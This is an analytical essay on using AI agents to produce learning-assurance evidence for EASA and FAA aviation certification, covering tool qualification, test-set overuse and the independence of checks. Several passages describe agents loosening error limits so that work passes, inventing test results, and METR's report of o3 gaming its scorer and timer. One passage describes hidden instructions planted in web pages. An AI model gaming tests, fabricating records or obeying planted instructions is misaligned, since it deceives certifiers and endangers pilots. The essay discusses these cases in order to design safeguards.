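AI agents could do much of the work that developers must record for learning assurance. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using other software, such as a training framework. The maker of the runway camera, for example, could give agents the system requirements and a computing budget. The agents would then gather and label the images, choose the network's architecture and training settings, run the tests and write the compliance documents for EASA.

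Older standards assume design "done by humans for humans", as SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA. That assumption already fails for a neural network's weights, which training sets, so EASA examines the human decisions around them, such as the choice of data and settings. If AI agents make those decisions too, EASA will have much less human design to examine.

### Records, judgements and responsibility

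EASA addresses its objectives to "the applicant", which is an organisation, so the wording rarely makes clear whether a person or a program has to do the work. The purpose of each objective is a more useful guide, so this table groups them by purpose. EASA does not use this grouping, and a few objectives would fit in more than one row.

| What the authority needs | Examples from Issue 02 | What agents could supply |
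|---|---|---|
| Records of what happened | Versions (CM-01), the origin of each image (DM-07), training curves (LM-05), test results (LM-09), coverage counts (LM-16) | Almost everything |
| Judgements | Whether the ODD is correct and complete (DA-07, DM-08), whether the data are complete enough (DM-07), how much error is acceptable (LM-02) | Proposals and analysis |
| Someone independent and answerable | Quality assurance (QA-01), responsibility for the product | Help with the work, but not the independence or the responsibility |

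EASA already encourages automating the records. Issue 02 describes MLOps, a set of practices for managing machine-learning development, and says that automated pipelines can build and test models quickly and reliably. EASA adds in a footnote that it is "not possible to completely automate all the process steps", citing labelling and designing input features as examples.

The footnote describes practice in early 2024 and does not forbid anything. Elsewhere in Issue 02, EASA accepts that annotation can be automatic. Four months later, the FAA's roadmap listed labelling data and generating other AI models among the uses of AI in design. The footnote would therefore be a weak reason to reject an agent's labels, but the applicant would still have to show that the labels meet the data quality requirements.

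Judgements are harder to hand over to an AI agent. EASA expects "appropriate subject matter experts" to validate the ODD by reviewing it (DA-07). An agent could read thousands of incident reports and suggest conditions that the experts had missed, perhaps including canals beside runways. But nobody can count the conditions still missing, so no score can show that the agent's list is good enough to replace the review.

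Setting the acceptable error is a different kind of judgement, because it means deciding what risk to impose on other people. An agent that both trains the network and sets its requirements can also turn a failure into a pass by raising the permitted error from 10 pixels to 12. People should fix these limits before the search begins, and the agent should not have permission to change them.

The last row of the table depends on organisations. An applicant could use one copy of a language model as the developer and another as the quality engineer, but both would have the same weights and would probably miss the same errors. Issue 02 does not discuss this arrangement, which would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of independent checking. The FAA states that the company remains responsible "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

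### When a tool needs qualification

Aviation already has rules for software that helps to make other software. The main standard is DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), which EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists alongside DO-178C. According to *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification*, the standard's definition of a tool covers any program that helps to develop, transform, test or analyse software.

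A tool needs qualification when it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C then assigns it a tool qualification level (TQL), which depends on the harm the tool could do and on the level of the flight software:

| What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool puts an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
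| The tool misses an error, and developers have also skipped other work because of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool misses an error in the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the most demanding. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says that the testing it requires approaches that of level A flight software.

Developers can avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output. A compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, could easily introduce an error into flight software. But developers seldom qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer. If the compiler has mistranslated the condition for the gear-warning horn, the horn test should fail.

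LM-03 applies the same idea to the training environment. The applicant must qualify the environment according to the credit it seeks, meaning the work it wants to skip because it trusts that environment. EASA states this objective in one sentence and offers no means of compliance for it. An applicant who claims no credit presumably has nothing to qualify. EASA also does not say whether the environment includes an agent that chooses the settings and starts the training runs, though such an agent affects the result at least as much as the framework does.

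### Qualifying an agent or checking its work

Qualifying the agent that develops the runway network would be very difficult. At level C the agent would need TQL-3, because a bad choice of data or settings could put an error into the flight software. The applicant would have to supply requirements for the agent and evidence of how it was designed and verified. A language model has the same traceability problem as the runway network, usually with far more weights and often with training data that the supplier keeps secret. The applicant would therefore need something like learning assurance for the agent before using it to provide learning assurance for the camera.

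An agent that only checks other work is a better candidate. It would need TQL-5, which mainly requires the applicant to show that the tool does what its users need in the setting where they use it. To test an agent that looks for wrong labels, engineers could plant 3,000 errors among correct labels. If the agent found them all, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of errors of that kind. The test would reveal little about kinds of error they didn't plant. They would also have to freeze the version of the language model and its instructions, because a supplier's update could change the result.

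For most of the work, checking the output is more realistic. Suppose agents have labelled 200,000 images. A person draws 300 at random, labels them without seeing the agents' answers and compares the two sets of labels. If none of the agents' 300 labels is seriously wrong, there is 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all their labels are. At 20 seconds per image, this takes 100 minutes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires a sample of 3,000 images and about 17 hours, compared with 1,100 hours to label the whole set by hand. The person has to draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that the agents can't take more care over those images.

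This approach does not work for claims in a compliance file about how the network was developed, for example that no test image influenced training, or that the agents discarded 40 networks before choosing this one. Nobody can recover these facts from the finished weights. To support such claims, the applicant needs controls that were already running during development, such as storage that the agents could not open and logs that they could not edit.

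### Ten thousand candidates and one test set

Automated search can make test results less reliable. An agent can train and compare thousands of networks, and whichever does best on a given set of images probably does so partly by luck. If 10,000 networks would each fail on 2% of images in service, and their errors on the test images were independent, the best-scoring network would fail on only about 1.5% of 10,000 test images. In practice, the networks would tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

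The held-out bound from Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this. For K networks chosen in advance, the limit on the chance that at least one test result is wrong by ε or more is K times the limit for a single network. Setting this equal to δ gives:

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

The table uses δ = 0.01.

| Candidates fixed in advance (K) | ε with 10,000 test images | Images needed to keep ε at 0.016 |
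|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 18,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 27,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.031 | 36,100 |

An applicant that tests 10,000 candidates needs less than three times as many images as an applicant that tests one, because the required number of images grows logarithmically with the number of candidates.

But the formula holds only if the developers fix the whole list before they see any results. An agent would normally study the scores and use them to design the next network. This can leak information about the test set even if the agent never sees an image or a label.

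Suppose the task is to detect whether an image contains a runway, and an agent submits 10,000 models that answer at random. Each scores close to 50%, as the formula predicts. The agent then combines them by keeping the answers of every model that scored above 50%, reversing those of every model that scored below, and taking a majority vote. The combined model would score about 79% on the same 10,000 images but would still be right only half the time on new ones. The 79% is misleading because the agent built the combined model from the earlier scores on those images, whereas the first 10,000 models were fixed in advance.

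The applicant can still calculate a bound for this kind of search, but it has to cover every network the agent might have tried. A test on 10,000 images has 10,001 possible scores, and each could lead to a different next network, so by the tenth round there are about 10³⁶ possible networks. The margin grows to 0.066 after 10 rounds, 0.21 after 100 and 0.68 after 1,000.

These margins describe the worst case, and ordinary searches seem to do much less damage. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Most networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and the team attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to overuse of the old ones. This is reassuring about human researchers, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that can send thousands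 of queries to one test set and is told to raise the score.

### Protecting the test set

EASA's separation of the data sets (DM-06) already provides the simplest remedy. The agents can search freely on the validation set, as long as the applicant then runs only the chosen network on the test set, and only once. The margin is then 0.016 again, however many networks the agents tried.

If that network fails and the applicant needs a new test set, labelling 10,000 new images would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. If every image had to come from a separate approach to keep the samples independent, collecting them would take nearly 1,500 flying hours at the rate Daedalean achieved in Florida.

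The applicant can plan for several attempts instead. Suppose an independent team holds the test images, answers only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. The agent tries a second network only if the first fails, so there is only one possible second network, one possible third, and so on. So the formula for candidates fixed in advance applies.

| Arrangement | ε with 10,000 test images | Main cost |
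|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.016 | A new test set after a failure |
| Up to 5 attempts, pass or fail only | 0.019 | Developers do not learn why a network failed |
| Up to 100 attempts, pass or fail only | 0.022 | The same, over a much longer search |
| 100 rounds with the exact scores | 0.21 | About 2.8 million images to bring ε back to 0.016 |

Five attempts would be a sensible compromise for the runway camera. Engineers would lose some diagnostic information, but they could still study failures on the validation set. The team could also add random noise to the scores, which allows more questions but requires a larger test set.

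None of these calculations holds if the agents can open the test images. Agents that manage the company's data often have broad access to its storage, and a script that gathers every available runway image could accidentally put test images into the training set. The test images should be stored where the agents can't reach them. It would be safer still to collect them after the developers have frozen the network and recorded a digital fingerprint of its weights.

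### What agents could improve

Agents could make the records much more complete. Few engineers enjoy documenting networks they have discarded, but an automated pipeline can record every run with its data, settings and result. If someone lowers the minimum visibility in the ODD from 2 km to 1.5 km, an agent can list the requirements, data cells and tests that the change affects. An authority could then rerun part of the work and check whether the results match, which is rarely practical when the process depends on one engineer's notes.

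In its roadmap, the FAA suggests that language models trained on the relevant standards might automate software development, testing and traceability with more assurance than manual work provides, and it makes research on this a high priority. It also suggests that, in the longer term, a single AI could read everything written about an aircraft, which no person can do for a modern one, and find gaps or contradictions in the safety reports. The FAA expected it to take three to six years to show that these safety uses of AI are feasible, and it warned that language models can invent material or miss requirements.

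Engineers have begun to build such tools for conventional software. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes language models that write high-level requirements in text and more detailed ones inside design models. The framework follows the objectives of DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. Following those objectives helps with form and consistency, but a well-formed requirement can still be wrong. For example, a language model could write that the gear warning must sound below 50 feet instead of 500, and the requirement could still have the right format and perfect traceability.

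### Shared mistakes and false records

A wrong requirement is more likely to survive if the checker has the same misunderstanding as the writer. Some runways have a displaced threshold, a marked line partway along the pavement that aircraft must land beyond. Suppose a labelling agent always marks the start of the pavement instead. A second agent built on the same language model may approve those labels. The test set's labels would contain the same mistake, so testing would not reveal it, and the network's guidance would lead pilots to land short.

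Estimates of how many errors remain can also be misleading. If an agent mislabels 1% of the images and an independent checker catches 95% of the errors, 0.05% of the images remain wrong. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, about 0.5% remain wrong, ten times as many. Checking with another company's language model might help, but suppliers often train on similar text and images. A person who labels a sample without seeing the agents' answers is a better safeguard, provided that person knows about displaced thresholds.

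False records are a separate danger. Engineers can invent test results, but they know that doing so is fraud and could end their careers. A language model can produce a plausible result for a test that was never run, simply because the document has a space for one. The FAA cautions that AI-generated content can be "inaccurate, misleading, or entirely false".

Agents have also found ways to get a good score without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported one case in 2025. It asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a calculation. The model's code found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the measurement of its own running time. An agent that writes the runway network's tests, runs them and reports the results would have similar opportunities to cheat. METR was looking for this behaviour and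 could read the code, but a reviewer who saw only the final report might not notice it.

For this reason, a training curve that the training framework saves automatically, in storage the agent can't edit, is good evidence, while a table that the agent typed into a document is only a claim. An applicant could require every number in the compliance file to link to such a log, and have a simple program compare the two. This would catch an invented result, but it would miss a badly designed test whose results were logged accurately.

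Agents that read outside material also create a security problem. EASA has provisions on data poisoning, where an attacker deliberately alters a data set. An attacker could also hide instructions to the agent in a web page or image description, such as telling it to leave out pictures from a particular airport.

### Reviewers who no longer understand the file

Even a truthful file is of little use if nobody can follow it. A reviewer who reads 20 pages an hour needs 100 hours for a 2,000-page file. If agents make it easy to produce 20,000 pages, reading them takes 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. The reviewer will then read a small part or use another AI to summarise the rest.

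Something similar may already be happening with drone waivers, with one AI reviewing applications that another AI wrote. In June 2025 an executive order told the FAA to start using AI tools to speed up its review of applications for waivers from the small-drone rules, according to Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*. The FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), which had a cancellation date of March 2026, limited the agency's staff to approved tools. A drone waiver usually involves far less risk than approving an airliner's equipment, so this is weak evidence of how the FAA would review a certification file.

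When the applicant's engineers choose the data and settings, they learn where the network is weak, and an authority can question them. If AI agents made all the choices, the person who signs the file may be unable to explain, for example, why the training set has so few images taken at dusk. An authority could test this in an interview by asking the signatory to defend a few decisions without the agents' help. Neither EASA nor the FAA has proposed such an interview, but it would suit the existing system, which relies on people who can answer for a design.

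Keeping the file short would also help. The agents could store complete logs for anyone who wants to investigate, while people write a brief argument that refers to them. The reviewer could then read the whole argument and choose which logs to check.

### What the authorities have said

The FAA has addressed the use of AI in development more directly than EASA has. In its roadmap, the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose AI they intend to use "in their systems, or in the development of documents", and to discuss a route to certification early on. The FAA would take a direct part in such projects because they are new and unusual.

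Read literally, the planned request would cover an engineer who used a chatbot to correct the grammar of a report. The FAA would learn more from a request that concentrated on decisions and evidence. For the runway camera, a useful disclosure would identify:

- the language models behind the agents, and their versions
- the decisions the agents made, and who reviewed each one
- the records that come from automatic logs, and those that an agent wrote
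- the agents' access to the test images, and the number of times anyone used them
- the checks that people left out because an agent had done them.

The last item is the credit that LM-03 already asks applicants to document, extended from the training software to the agents that run it.

EASA's published work is mainly about AI inside aviation systems. The learning assurance objectives in Issue 02 include no separate rule for AI that does the development work. The common framework in NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations. Even when EASA adds generative AI, rules for a language model that talks to pilots may not settle whether such a model may label the test images for a camera.

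Until one of the authorities decides, an applicant can use agents under the existing rules, but must persuade the authority that other checks would catch the agents' mistakes. This will be easiest at level D, where a failure has minor effects and the tests are short enough for people to repeat. At level C, the applicant would be wise to agree in advance on who will hold the test set and which decisions people will make, because it cannot add either safeguard after the agents have finished.
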